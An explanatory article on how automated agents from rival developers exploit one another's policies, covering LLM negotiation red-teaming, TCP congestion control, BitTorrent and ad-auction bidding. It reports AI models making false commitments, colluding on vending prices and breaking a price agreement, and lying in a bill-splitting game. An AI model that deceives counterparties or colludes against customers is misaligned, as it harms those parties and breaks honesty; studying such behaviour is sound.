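# How AI systems from competing developers learn to exploit one another's policies, and what common protocols can do about it

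## What it means for one system to exploit another's policy

Firms increasingly leave buying, selling, bidding and driving to software, which deals with other firms' software. When two such systems interact repeatedly, one can learn how the other responds and profit from those responses. Engineers encountered this problem on the early internet, and it has since appeared in online advertising, share trading, retail pricing and blockchain markets. It now also concerns AI agents, which are systems built on large language models that act for a user or a firm. The terms for describing the problem come mostly from game theory, and a small invented example is enough to introduce them.

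### A worked example

Suppose a firm sells a machine part that costs it $60 to supply. It lists the part at $100 and has a program negotiate with buyers. The program responds to any offer by proposing the price halfway between that offer and $100, and it refuses any deal below $65. A buyer who values the part at $100 offers $80. The sale closes at $90, so the buyer gains $10 and the seller gains $30.

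Another developer's purchasing program now buys a part every day and varies its opening offer. An offer of $60 leads to a price of $80, $40 leads to $70, and $30 leads to $65. The seller refuses an offer of $20. After these few trials the program settles on $30, and from then on the buyer gains $35 on each part and the seller gains $5.

The seller's halfway rule is a *policy*, meaning a written or learned rule that a system uses to decide what to do based on what it observes. Opening at $30 is the *best response* to it, meaning the policy that earns the most against the other side's policy. To *exploit* a policy is to gain at another system's expense through actions that work only because of how that system responds. The $30 offer exploits the halfway rule, since a seller with a fixed price of $90 would turn it down.

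Real language models have lost money in much the same way in laboratory tests. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had two players divide 100 units. Each player had a cost of 30, so a deal left 40 units of profit to share. The researchers kept one model fixed while a search procedure rewrote its opponent's instructions, keeping the versions that earned the most. Before the search, the opponent made between 20 and 22 units against each of six models, about an even split. Afterwards it made 65 against GPT-OSS-120B and 39.1 against GPT-5.2, the most resistant of the six. When the opponent made 65, the fixed model received 5 units and lost 25, though it would have lost nothing by refusing the deal. The search used only profit as feedback, yet it produced opponents that used probing, extreme opening figures and false commitments.

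Suppose the seller's developer notices the losses and switches to a program that adapts its posted price. The price starts at $100, falls by $5 after a day without a sale, rises by $1 after a day with one, and never drops below $65. Theorists call such a program a *learner* because it adapts by a fixed update rule. A purchasing program that buys only when the price is under $100 falls into a six-day cycle. It passes at $100, then buys at $95, $96, $97, $98 and $99, and gains $15 per cycle.

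An *optimizer* knows or infers the update rule and plans around it. It buys nothing for seven days, until the price reaches $65. Then it buys on five days out of every six, at $65 to $69, and gains $165 per cycle. Its early restraint illustrates a general point in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) that each action changes the learner's experience and therefore its later responses, and that a profitable plan may pass through situations no constant strategy would reach.

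A useful benchmark for a policy is the player's *Stackelberg value*, which is what the player can earn by committing openly to one strategy and letting the other side best respond. If the seller could permanently commit to a price of $100, the buyer would gain nothing by refusing, and the seller would earn $40 a part. (At $99, the buyer would strictly prefer to buy, and the seller would earn $39.) A buyer that could commit to $60 would likewise earn $40 a part. The halfway rule was also a commitment, but it earned the seller only $5 once the buyer had found its best response.

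Let x be the committing side's strategy, R(x) the set of replies that earn the other side the most against x, and u(x, r) what the committing side earns when the reply is r. The Stackelberg value is the largest u(x, r) over every x and every r in R(x). The strategy may assign fixed probabilities to several actions, and *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) assumes that the committing side cannot back out.

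The value matters because, under mild conditions, an optimizer can secure about that much per round against a broad class of learners, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proved that the optimizer can get more in some games.

### Four things that resemble exploitation

An exploit works against opponents with particular habits, while a better system beats most opponents whatever their habits. In rock-paper-scissors, always throwing paper is the best response to a program that throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, but it loses every round to a program that always throws scissors. Choosing evenly at random breaks even on average against every program, including the one that favors rock.

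Researchers who work on poker therefore measure the two abilities separately. The agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) earned more than a baseline agent against every weak opponent tried in two miniature poker games. Its developers then tested it against equilibrium play, the poker counterpart of choosing at random, to make sure it had not become weak itself. Such weakness did appear in the experiments of *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), where a full best response to the opponent with the mildest faults was the most exploitable strategy compared.

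Collusion differs from exploitation in that both systems gain and a third party, such as the customer, loses. A simulation by the testing company Andon Labs produced both behaviors in one episode. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that three models from different developers ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices, which is collusion. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which exploits any partner that keeps to the minimum. Even so, it finished behind Claude Opus 5, which had the highest average balance, $11,182.

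When systems fail to coordinate, none of them benefits. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

Some cases fall between a missing convention and an exploit. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had five agents split a restaurant bill over ten rounds, announcing what they would order before each round. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each agent earns more by ordering the expensive one itself. One Llama-4-Maverick agent playing with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents averaged 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With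 four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37.

The gap appeared in the first round, before the other agents could have learned anything about the Llama agent. The Llama agent behaved as if announcements were promises, while the others treated them as non-binding. This mismatch in conventions caused the gap, but it had the same effect on the Llama agent as an exploit, because a false announcement of "cheap" benefited the majority only because the Llama agent acted on it.

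Exploiting a system's policy differs from breaking into the system, which means getting past its controls, for instance with stolen passwords or altered code. The purchasing program in the example only sent offers, as the seller had invited it to do. The distinction is less clear with language models, because the text of an offer can also contain instructions that hijack the model reading it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier work in which people got the better of model negotiators by adversarial prompting and by plain persistence. Persistence is exploitation in the sense used here, but a prompt that hijacks the model is closer to a break-in.

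### The conditions that make it possible

To find the $30 offer, the purchasing program needed several sales and had to see the price that each offer produced. Repeated meetings and visible responses usually go together, and theory gives some idea of how much visibility an optimizer needs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved that an optimizer cannot reliably steer a learner to the Stackelberg outcome if it doesn't know the learner's payoffs and knows only that the learner belongs to a broad class of "no-regret" algorithms. It needs more specific information about either the learner's payoffs or the learner's update rule.

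What the optimizer learns about a policy must also stay true long enough to use. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training opponents against frozen copies of it. Because the copies could not adapt, each opponent faced a fixed problem, for which a small neural network was enough. Some commercial models behave almost as if frozen without being told to. In the bargaining tests of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini rarely adapted from one scenario to the next, and GPT-4.1-nano kept to an approach that favoured the seller even without market facts to support it. Newer models have since overtaken both of these small models, so the finding is more useful as an example of a nearly fixed policy than as a description of current agents.

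Exploitation also requires the systems' interests to conflict, at least partly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, links deceptive bargaining to settings where the parties pursue divergent goals. The buyer and seller in the example both want a sale and disagree only about how to divide $40.

### Why separate developers make it more likely

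A single firm that owned both programs would gain nothing by moving $25 from one to the other. When the programs belong to separate firms, each firm answers only to its own customers, so the buyer's developer gains from the transfer and has no reason to spare the seller or warn the seller's developer about the flaw.

The seller's developer is also unlikely to find the flaw in its own tests. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and they named commercial secrecy as one obstacle to joint testing. Academic work has a similar gap. Shi and colleagues point out that most strategic evaluations use groups of agents that all run the same model. A shared arena where organisations could test their agents against one another would help, but the methods for running one are still under development, according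 to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

Developers also keep their policies private. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four agents. Secrecy gives some protection, but a rival that can send offers and read the replies does not need the source code to find a weakness. Outside researchers who might have reported the weakness have less information to work with.

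If the seller's program handles 1,000 sales a day, an exploit worth $25 a sale costs the seller $25,000 a day, and anyone who tests one copy of the program can learn how all the copies behave. Nearly all the agents in the index run on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Two agents built on the same model can still have different policies, because their developers add their own instructions and tools. But both may share a tendency of the underlying model, such as conceding too early.

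### How *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* classifies the problem

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI systems into three modes. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, *conflict* when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and *collusion* when agents cooperate where they should compete. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

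The report has no separate category for exploitation. It defines conflict as any outcome, among agents with partly opposed goals, that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. A price of $65 instead of $90 does not qualify, because it moves $25 from the seller to the buyer and wastes nothing. The optimizer that waited seven days does cause conflict, because each day without a sale wastes $40 of possible gain. A classification based on waste therefore includes exploits that waste value but omits those that only transfer it, although the losing side may care just as much about the transfer.

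The report also discusses exploitation elsewhere. Its discussion of commitment describes an agent that binds itself to a cooperative course while others adapt to take advantage. It compares this to the "Endless Shrimp" deal that some have blamed for the bankruptcy of the restaurant chain Red Lobster. The discussion of safety warns of large rewards for agents that learn another's weaknesses through repeated interaction, and the discussion of ethics considers stronger agents exploiting weaker ones, which it calls "agentic inequality". Much of this was a forecast. *New Report*, the February 2025 announcement by the report's publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation, said that most of the dynamics described had not yet emerged.

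### Four kinds of remedy

The seller's developer can change the agent by dropping the halfway rule or having the program ignore offers below $70. Wang and colleagues similarly condensed the episodes their models lost into short rules and added these to the models' prompts. Most of the attacks that had worked before then failed. The developer can make such changes alone and immediately, but a rule written against known attacks may not stop those found by a new search.

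One option is to change the rules of the venue, meaning the exchange, auction, marketplace or network where the systems meet. A marketplace for machine parts could slow probing by allowing each buyer one sealed offer a week, or it could charge a fee for each failed offer. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply. Such rules bind every participant, whoever built its software, but only inside that venue.

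Developers can agree on a *common protocol*, a shared set of rules for messages or conduct that their systems follow. A protocol that marked each announcement as binding or non-binding would address the mismatch that made the Llama agent lose its share of the dinner. Developers may adopt a protocol voluntarily, or a law may require it (a mandate). If adoption is voluntary, developers may choose different standards or implement the same one differently, and systems that don't follow a cooperative rule can easily exploit those that do.

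One option is to *punish the conduct* through fines, lawsuits or exclusion from the venue. This requires tracing the conduct to a responsible party, and Hammond and colleagues suggest unique identifiers for agents as one aid to trust and monitoring. They also note that liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, and that courts have so far said little about what developers and users of AI agents should expect from them. The authority must also decide what to forbid. A purchasing program that opens at $30 is bargaining hard, which is ordinarily legal, and a rule broad enough to prohibit that would also prohibit what many human buyers do.

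## Network software that gained from others' restraint, from the late 1980s

Since the late 1980s the internet has depended on programs that voluntarily slow down when a link is crowded. Data travels in small chunks called packets. When packets reach a router faster than the outgoing link can carry them, the router queues them, and it drops new arrivals once the queue is full. Most internet providers forward packets in order of arrival and do little to limit how much each sender transmits, as Philip, Seshan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*. So on a crowded link, a sender that transmits twice as fast as its neighbor gets twice the throughput.

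### How senders share a link

In TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, a *congestion control algorithm* on the sender's computer sets the sending rate. The receiver sends back acknowledgements of the packets it gets. The classic algorithm, best known in a version called Reno, raises the rate by a fixed amount each round trip and halves it when a packet is lost. In 1989 Chiu and Jain proved that senders following this pattern reach equal rates under certain conditions, such as losing packets at the same moments. Real networks rarely meet those conditions, but the pattern still gave predictable results and seldom left a sender with no bandwidth.

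Suppose a link carries 120 packets per round trip and has no queue. Two senders each add one packet per round trip until the total reaches 120, when both lose packets. If both then halve their rates, each drops from 60 to 30 and needs 30 round trips to return to 60, so each averages 45 packets per round trip.

If one sender instead cuts its rate by only a tenth, it sends 54 packets after the first loss, while the other, which still halves its rate, sends 30. Both add 18 before the next loss, reaching 72 and 48. The gap widens with each loss until the halving sender moves between 10 and 20 packets and the aggressive one between 90 and 100. Their averages are then 15 and 95, so the aggressive sender has 86% of the traffic. It has gained 50 packets, 30 from the other sender and 20 from capacity that two halving senders would have left idle.

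Packets are now lost every 10 round trips instead of every 30, and each loss makes the restrained sender halve its rate again. MIT's course note *Preparation for Recitation 14* (2009) describes the same spiral. The aggressive rule is an exploit because its advantage depends on the other sender slowing down. If both senders cut their rates by a tenth, they share equally again but lose packets every six round trips. If no sender slowed down, the network could reach *congestion collapse*, in which links stay busy but deliver little useful data.

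### Receivers that speed up the sender

A downloader can cheat even though the sender sets the rate. *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed three ways to do it, all through the acknowledgements that the downloader sends back.

At the start of a connection, a standard sender increases the amount of data it keeps in transit by up to one full packet for every acknowledgement of new data. In *ACK division*, the receiver acknowledges a single packet in several pieces, for example three, and gets three increases instead of one. *DupACK spoofing* relies on repeated acknowledgements, which normally mean that a later packet has arrived while an earlier one is missing. A sender recovering from a loss transmits another packet for each repeat, so the receiver sends fake repeats. In *optimistic ACKing*, the receiver acknowledges data before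 it arrives. This also speeds up the sender, but if the network loses a packet that the receiver has already acknowledged, the receiver may never get it.

Savage and colleagues built a client with these tricks in fewer than 75 lines of Linux code. It fetched most web pages in two round trips and worked against all the popular operating systems of the time, although Linux 2.2 resisted ACK division and Windows NT 4 resisted the false repeats. The senders had no bugs to fix, because they were following a specification written on the assumption that receivers were honest.

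Simple patches could stop some of this, for example by having the sender count confirmed bytes instead of acknowledgements. The researchers also proposed a general solution, the *cumulative nonce*. Each packet carries a random number, and the receiver must return the running sum of the numbers it has received. A receiver that hasn't seen a packet can only guess its number, so lying can only slow its own download. Even a one-bit number catches persistent lying with high probability.

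A selfish receiver has no reason to install the nonce, because it limits the receiver's speed. Savage and colleagues suggested bundling the nonce with another feature or giving limited service to receivers without it. A later draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, proposed measures that senders could adopt by themselves, but these offered no protection against senders that misbehave.

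### BitTyrant and BitTorrent's tit-for-tat

BitTorrent's designers expected selfish users. People who want the same file form a *swarm* and upload pieces of it to one another. Every ten seconds, a standard client chooses the peers that have recently sent it data fastest and divides its upload capacity equally among them. It also uploads to a few randomly chosen peers, which gives newcomers pieces to trade and helps the client find faster peers.

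*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) traces the weakness to each client's equal division of upload capacity among its chosen partners. A peer only has to send data to a partner faster than the slowest of that partner's current partners, and it gets nothing extra for sending more. The researchers estimate that a client giving each partner 100 kilobytes per second could cut this to 15 and reduce its chance of getting data back by only 1%. A further cut to 10 would reduce the chance by roughly 40%.

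Their client, BitTyrant, searches for that threshold much as the purchasing program in the machine-part example searched for the lowest acceptable offer. It lowers its upload rate to a partner by 10% after the partner has sent data back for three rounds, and raises it by 20% if the partner stops sending. It ranks partners by how much they return per unit of upload and uploads to the best ones first until it has no capacity left. BitTyrant needed no change to the BitTorrent protocol, which left such choices to each client's developer.

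The researchers ran BitTyrant and an unmodified copy of Azureus, then the most popular client, side by side in 114 real swarms with the same upload limit. BitTyrant was faster by a median factor of 1.72, and a quarter of its downloads finished in half the time or less. BitTyrant helped little where the few peers with complete copies were slow, because there was too little data to trade.

Piatek and colleagues set up a swarm of 350 research computers to test what would happen if everyone used BitTyrant. Downloads became faster on average as long as all the clients contributed their full capacity, because fast peers found good partners sooner. When fast peers withheld the upload capacity that brought them no benefit, the average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for a slow peer and from 108 to 190 seconds for a peer uploading 100 kilobytes per second. Even then, each user did better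 with BitTyrant than with a standard client.

BitTyrant clients could also recognize one another and switch to a stricter block-for-block exchange, which limited how much they could take from each other. This worked without a new standard because users already had a selfish reason to install the program.

### Google's BBR and the older CUBIC

For years nearly every TCP sender followed Reno or a close relative, so senders had few differences to exploit. Vegas, a 1994 alternative, offered shorter delays and shared well with other Vegas connections, but it got so little throughput when competing with Reno that engineers abandoned it. CUBIC, which like Reno slows down after packet losses, later became the default in Linux and was still the internet's dominant congestion control algorithm according to *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026).

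Google introduced BBR in 2016. Its first version largely ignored packet loss and instead estimated the path's capacity and shortest delay. In one of Google's own tests, a BBR connection took 40% of a link and left 60% to a CUBIC connection. *Modeling BBR's Interactions With Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) examined the same setting with 16 CUBIC connections. The BBR connection still took 40%, leaving each CUBIC connection less than 4%. An equal split among all 17 connections would have given each about 6%.

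BBR pushes other traffic aside until its data in transit reaches a cap, and nothing in the calculation of that cap reflects how many others are present. In the 2019 model, the combined share of the loss-based connections is

p = 1/2 − 1/(2X) − 4N/q

X is the queue size divided by the amount of data the path itself holds in one round trip, N is the number of BBR connections, and q is the queue size in packets. BBR gets the rest, reduced by the time it spends paused to remeasure the delay. When X = 1, CUBIC gets nothing under the formula. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, repeated the tests on a national research network and found that the model fit well, with a typical error of about seven percentage points.

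Philip and colleagues consider BBR's unfairness an accident. Nobody had trained it against CUBIC, but BBR got more of the bandwidth because it kept sending when CUBIC slowed down. Google responded in 2019 with BBRv2, which reacted to packet losses and generally got less than an equal share against CUBIC. BBRv3 followed in 2023 and falls between the first two versions. All Google sites had moved to it by 2025.

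BBRv3's fairness depends heavily on the path. On links with round trips of 30 to 40 milliseconds, Sarpkaya and colleagues found that it took a nearly equal share when queues were short and a smaller one when they were long. They suggest it does more damage on slower paths, where CUBIC takes longer to recover from each loss.

The results in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fit that explanation. Across 3,500 experiments, BBRv3 showed a large improvement over the first version, but not in every setting. In one, a CUBIC connection shared a 200-megabit-per-second link with two BBRv3 connections, with a round-trip time of 160 milliseconds. An equal share would have been about 67 megabits per second. CUBIC averaged 22.68 over the full three minutes, but only 4.16 once the rates had settled, so a short test would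 have missed most of the harm.

Router behavior also matters, since some routers mark packets as an early warning of congestion instead of dropping them. *BBRv3 in the public Internet* (Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, 2024) found that, with marking enabled, one BBRv3 connection could take more than 99% of a link shared with five CUBIC connections. Over Wi-Fi, *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (2025) reported that BBRv3 dominated CUBIC in a plain first-come queue, but that the two coexisted better under CAKE, a queueing method that enforces sharing. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) found large swings, with one algorithm rising toward 7.5 megabits per second while the other fell to 2 or 3. *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026) found that BBRv3 did not consistently dominate downloads on Starlink's satellite network.

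A service can also take more of a link by opening several connections at once, because congestion control divides capacity among connections, not companies. The file-sharing service Mega does this. In tests by Philip et al. (2024), services running beside Mega got 63% of their fair share on average, and some got less than 20%. YouTube, which used BBR, was among the least disruptive services they tested.

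Learned algorithms raise the same problem. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) tested Aurora, a congestion controller trained by trial and error, and found that it took 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput on a shared link. Two adjustments meant to make copies of Aurora share with each other backfired with CUBIC, because Aurora then sent more when CUBIC slowed down. Changing the penalty for lost packets made Aurora back off sooner and reduced the ratio to 5.2. A developer who tested Aurora only against itself could easily have picked one of the adjustments that backfired.

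### What the standards ask

The IETF published guidelines for new congestion control algorithms in 2007 as RFC 5033 and replaced them in 2025 with RFC 9743, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst. Developers who want the IETF's endorsement must test a new algorithm against the standard ones on a shared link and assess whether it could starve them. The evaluation should count lost capacity, added delay and packet loss as harm. It should also explore what happens when senders, receivers or routers break the rules, which covers the weakness that Savage and colleagues found.

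The guidelines set no numerical limits and do not require equal sharing with Reno or CUBIC. They also apply only to algorithms whose developers seek publication. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that developers deploy algorithms without waiting for the IETF. CUBIC carried a significant fraction of TCP connections before anyone submitted a description of it in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023. Google likewise used BBR widely while BBR was still an internal research project. BBRv3 must now coexist better with CUBIC to be standardized, according to Ware and colleagues, but Google's sites already run it.

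Criticism seems to have had more effect. Google revised BBR after researchers published its flaws and the press reported them, though Mega had not fixed its behavior when Philip and colleagues wrote. They propose voluntary audits in which a company states the worst outcome it will accept for competing traffic and a deadline for fixing violations, such as at least 25% of a fair share and 180 days. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024) instead proposes changing the network so that a connection's share no longer depends on its algorithm. This would remove the incentive to use aggressive algorithms, but network operators would have to adopt it, and the evidence so far comes from calculations, simulations and emulated networks.

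### Why the network did not collapse

According to Savage and colleagues, cheating wasn't widespread because web servers, which could easily send too fast, had an economic interest in sharing, while users, who wanted faster downloads, supposedly had no way to force them. Their own attack showed that users did have a way. Piatek and colleagues gave a simpler explanation for BitTorrent, which is that most people run the software as it comes and don't try to cheat. If so, what a few developers choose matters more than what millions of users are tempted to do.

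Philip and colleagues emphasize that large companies have their own reasons for restraint. A company that opens many connections needs them to share capacity with one another. It also wants to avoid bad press, and to show restraint so that its competitors will do the same. The researchers knew of no public dispute between service providers over congestion control. Mega's behavior, however, suggests that not every company shows this restraint.

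Spare capacity may be just as important. A family with a 300-megabit connection can stream several films at 50 megabits each without the streams competing for bandwidth. If so, exploitation would be more common where connections are slow, and good behavior in wealthy countries would be weak evidence of how well the norms hold when capacity is scarce. The available measurements cannot settle this, because outside researchers have no access to the congested links at the core of the internet.

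## Automated bidders in online advertising, from 2002

Search engines auction the advertising space beside their results separately for each search term. GoTo, later renamed Overture and now owned by Yahoo, introduced this method in 1997. An advertiser chose a keyword and bid an amount per click on its ad. The highest bidder got the top position on the page and the next highest got the second. Each paid its own bid for every click, which makes this a *first-price auction*. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction*, attribute the method's quick success to ease of use, low entry costs and transparency.

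The auction never closed, so advertisers could change their bids at any time, and the order of the ads changed with them. Some advertisers used an *autobidder*, software that sets an advertiser's bids automatically. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the program raised the bid one cent at a time to get the best position it could within that limit. It also lowered the bid whenever it could keep the same position. For example, if the top advertiser was paying $0.80 and the next bid was $0.60, the program would cut the top bid to $0.61.

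### A cycle of bids on Overture

Two such programs could keep each other's bids moving indefinitely. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) gives an example in which a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another, and the lowest allowed bid is $0.05. The 60-cent advertiser bids $0.60, and the 80-cent advertiser takes the top position with $0.61. The 60-cent advertiser cannot profitably bid higher, and it will stay in second place however little it bids, so it drops to $0.05. The 80-cent advertiser then cuts its bid to $0.06, which is all it needs to stay on top.

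At this price the 60-cent advertiser wants the top position again. It bids $0.07, the other bids $0.08, and they continue upward a cent at a time. Once the 80-cent advertiser reaches $0.60, its rival would have to pay $0.61 for a click worth $0.60, so the rival drops its bid to $0.05 and the cycle starts again.

To compare this with another kind of auction, suppose there is only one position to sell and the price spends equal time at each step. If v is the lower of the two values and m is the minimum bid, the average price per click is

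(v + m)/2 = ($0.60 + $0.05)/2 = $0.325

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. If both advertisers bid what a click is worth to them, the one who values a click at $0.80 wins every click and pays $0.60. The cycle earns the search engine a little over half as much as this auction would.

The advertisers gain most of what the search engine loses. The 80-cent advertiser has the top position half the time, and its average profit rises from $0.20 to about $0.24 for every click the search engine sells. The 60-cent advertiser's average profit rises from nothing to about $0.14. The remaining $0.10 of the search engine's loss benefits no one, because half the clicks go to the advertiser that values them less.

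Each program makes the best response to the bid it currently faces, without planning for the other's next move, so neither is exploiting the other. But Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz note that the advertiser who reacted fastest had a substantial advantage, which encouraged spending on software whose only purpose was to play the auction better.

Edelman and Ostrovsky obtained every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 15, 2002 to June 14, 2003. For most keywords, most of the time, bids cycled in a sawtooth pattern, rising gradually and then dropping suddenly. They then estimated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey-type auction, in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part, and an advertiser does best by bidding its true value.

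Under Vickrey rules, popular keywords (those averaging at least ten bidders) would have brought in 7% to 9% more revenue, depending on how the keywords are weighted. But more than nine in ten of all keywords would have brought in less than they did, and the average keyword would have brought in 66% of its actual revenue. A winner with few competitors pays little under these rules because its win takes little away from anyone else.

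Edelman and Ostrovsky consider popular keywords the better guide, since valuable keywords attract more bidders over time. They also treat their figures as lower bounds, because they took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value for a click, and the true value may have been higher. But they had no data on clicks, and they assumed that everyone would bid truthfully under the new rules. The cycles are well documented, but their cost to Overture is an estimate that applies only to crowded markets.

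### Second-price auctions and bid jamming

Google introduced a different rule in February 2002 with a service called AdWords Select. In the rule's simplest form, an advertiser pays one cent more than the bid directly below its own. The 80-cent advertiser can now bid $0.80, pay $0.61 and ignore small changes in its rival's bid, because the auction, rather than an autobidder, keeps the price one cent above that bid. Overture later switched to the same rule.

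This rule matches the ordinary second-price auction only when a single position is for sale. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe a page with two positions, which get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If all three bid truthfully, the $10 advertiser pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour (ignoring the extra cent). A Vickrey-type auction would charge it $600 an hour, made up of $400 for the 100 clicks it takes from the $4 advertiser and $200 for the 100 clicks the $2 advertiser would otherwise have received.

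None of the three can gain by changing its bid in that example, but a small change in the numbers can make truthful bidding a mistake. Suppose the second position gets 190 clicks an hour. The $10 advertiser earns $1,200 an hour at the top, where it keeps $6 on each of 200 clicks. If it bids $3 instead, it falls to second place, pays $2 a click and earns $1,520.

The new rule also allowed a deliberate form of exploitation called *bid jamming*, in which an advertiser bids just below a rival to raise the rival's price. In the original example, with 200 and 100 clicks, the $4 advertiser could raise its bid to $9.99. It would stay in second place and still pay $2 a click, but the $10 advertiser would pay $9.99 instead of $4, and its profit would fall from $1,200 an hour to $2.

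Jamming can also profit the jammer directly. If the $10 advertiser has a daily budget of $2,000, jamming uses it up in one hour instead of two and a half. That advertiser's ad then disappears for the rest of the day, and the jammer moves to the top at $2 a click, which doubles the jammer's profit from $200 to $400 an hour.

The tactic is risky against an opponent that reacts. If the $10 advertiser lowers its bid to $9.98, the jammer takes the top position and pays $9.98 for clicks worth $4, a loss of almost $1,200 an hour. Jamming therefore works best against a bid that stays fixed or changes slowly. Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, point out that an advertiser must learn about its rival's bid to jam it. They add that search marketing experts commonly recommended the practice and advertisers used it widely.

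Bidding wars also continued under the second-price rule. For nearly two weeks in March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes. The median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes on both sites. For "mesothelioma", a cancer that attracts law firms' advertising, two websites repeatedly replaced each other at the top of Yahoo every 7 to 21 minutes.

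Two websites alternated in the top ad position for "arthritis" on Google. One often held the position for hours and regained it within about 14 minutes each time the other took it. The researchers suspected that a fast bidding program was competing with a slow one or with a person. They could see only the rankings and not the bids, so they could not rule out technical causes.

Zhang and Feng analyzed bids from Yahoo's first-price auctions and from the second-price auctions of Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and found evidence of cycles in both. Their model also explains why farsighted advertisers might take part in these cycles. In the first-price version, two advertisers outbid each other by the smallest possible step until the price reaches a threshold. The one that values clicks more then jumps to the highest bid its rival could afford for the top position. The rival drops to the minimum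 bid, which lets both pay less for a while. Unlike Overture's autobidders, the advertiser that jumps acts on an estimate of its rival's limit.

Edelman and Ostrovsky considered allowing advertisers to change their bids only a few times a day. They expected this to reduce strategic bidding but not end it, and warned that it could delay legitimate changes or even make collusion easier. Search engines could also have adopted Vickrey-type payments. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that search engines didn't do so because these payments are hard to explain to advertisers, switching would be costly, and revenue might fall if advertisers were slow to raise their bids.

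Many advertisers now give their autobidder a goal instead of a maximum bid, which gives rivals another way to jam it. Suppose an autobidder places the same bid on two keywords that get equal numbers of clicks, and buys as many clicks as it can at an average price of no more than $1. A rival bids $0.40 on the first keyword and $1.40 on the second, where $1.40 is what a click is worth to the rival. In a second-price auction, the autobidder can win both keywords at an average of $0.90 per click.

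The rival now raises its bid on the first keyword to $0.90. Winning both keywords would cost the autobidder $1.15 on average, so it lowers its bid and loses the second. Its average then falls to $0.90, so it can raise its bid and win the second keyword again. As it goes back and forth, it can afford only a quarter of the clicks on the second keyword. The rival, which had none of those clicks before, gets the other three quarters. Its $0.90 bid costs it nothing as long as it keeps losing the first keyword. The autobidder meets its target throughout, so an advertiser that checks only the average price may not notice the problem.

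### The return to first-price auctions in display advertising

Publishers such as news sites sell ad space on their pages in a separate market called display advertising. An auction runs while the page loads, and bids are usually stated per thousand views. Google runs tools at each stage of this market. Advertisers buy through Google Ads (also called AdWords) or, if they are large, through DV360. AdX is an exchange that compares the bids, and DFP is the publisher's *ad server*, the program that selects which ad fills the space.

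Display exchanges also began with second-price auctions, but the rule worked badly once publishers started offering the same space to several exchanges at once, a practice called *header bidding*. Suppose the bids on one exchange are $5 and $2, and those on another are $3 and $2.50. The first exchange offers the publisher $2 and the second offers $2.50, so the advertiser willing to pay $5 loses. A first-price auction avoids this problem because each exchange passes on its highest bid. Other exchanges moved to first-price auctions over the following years, and AdX followed in 2019.

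A second-price auction also requires trust, because the winner has to believe that another bid set the price. Suppose an exchange has learned that an advertiser usually bids $5, and it sets a minimum price of $4.50 for that advertiser alone. If the next bid is $2, the advertiser pays $4.50 instead of $2. The exchange is exploiting the advertiser's habit of bidding truthfully, which is the right policy in an honest second-price auction. Theorists have proved that, in an extreme version of this, a seller can take nearly everything from certain kinds of learning buyers.

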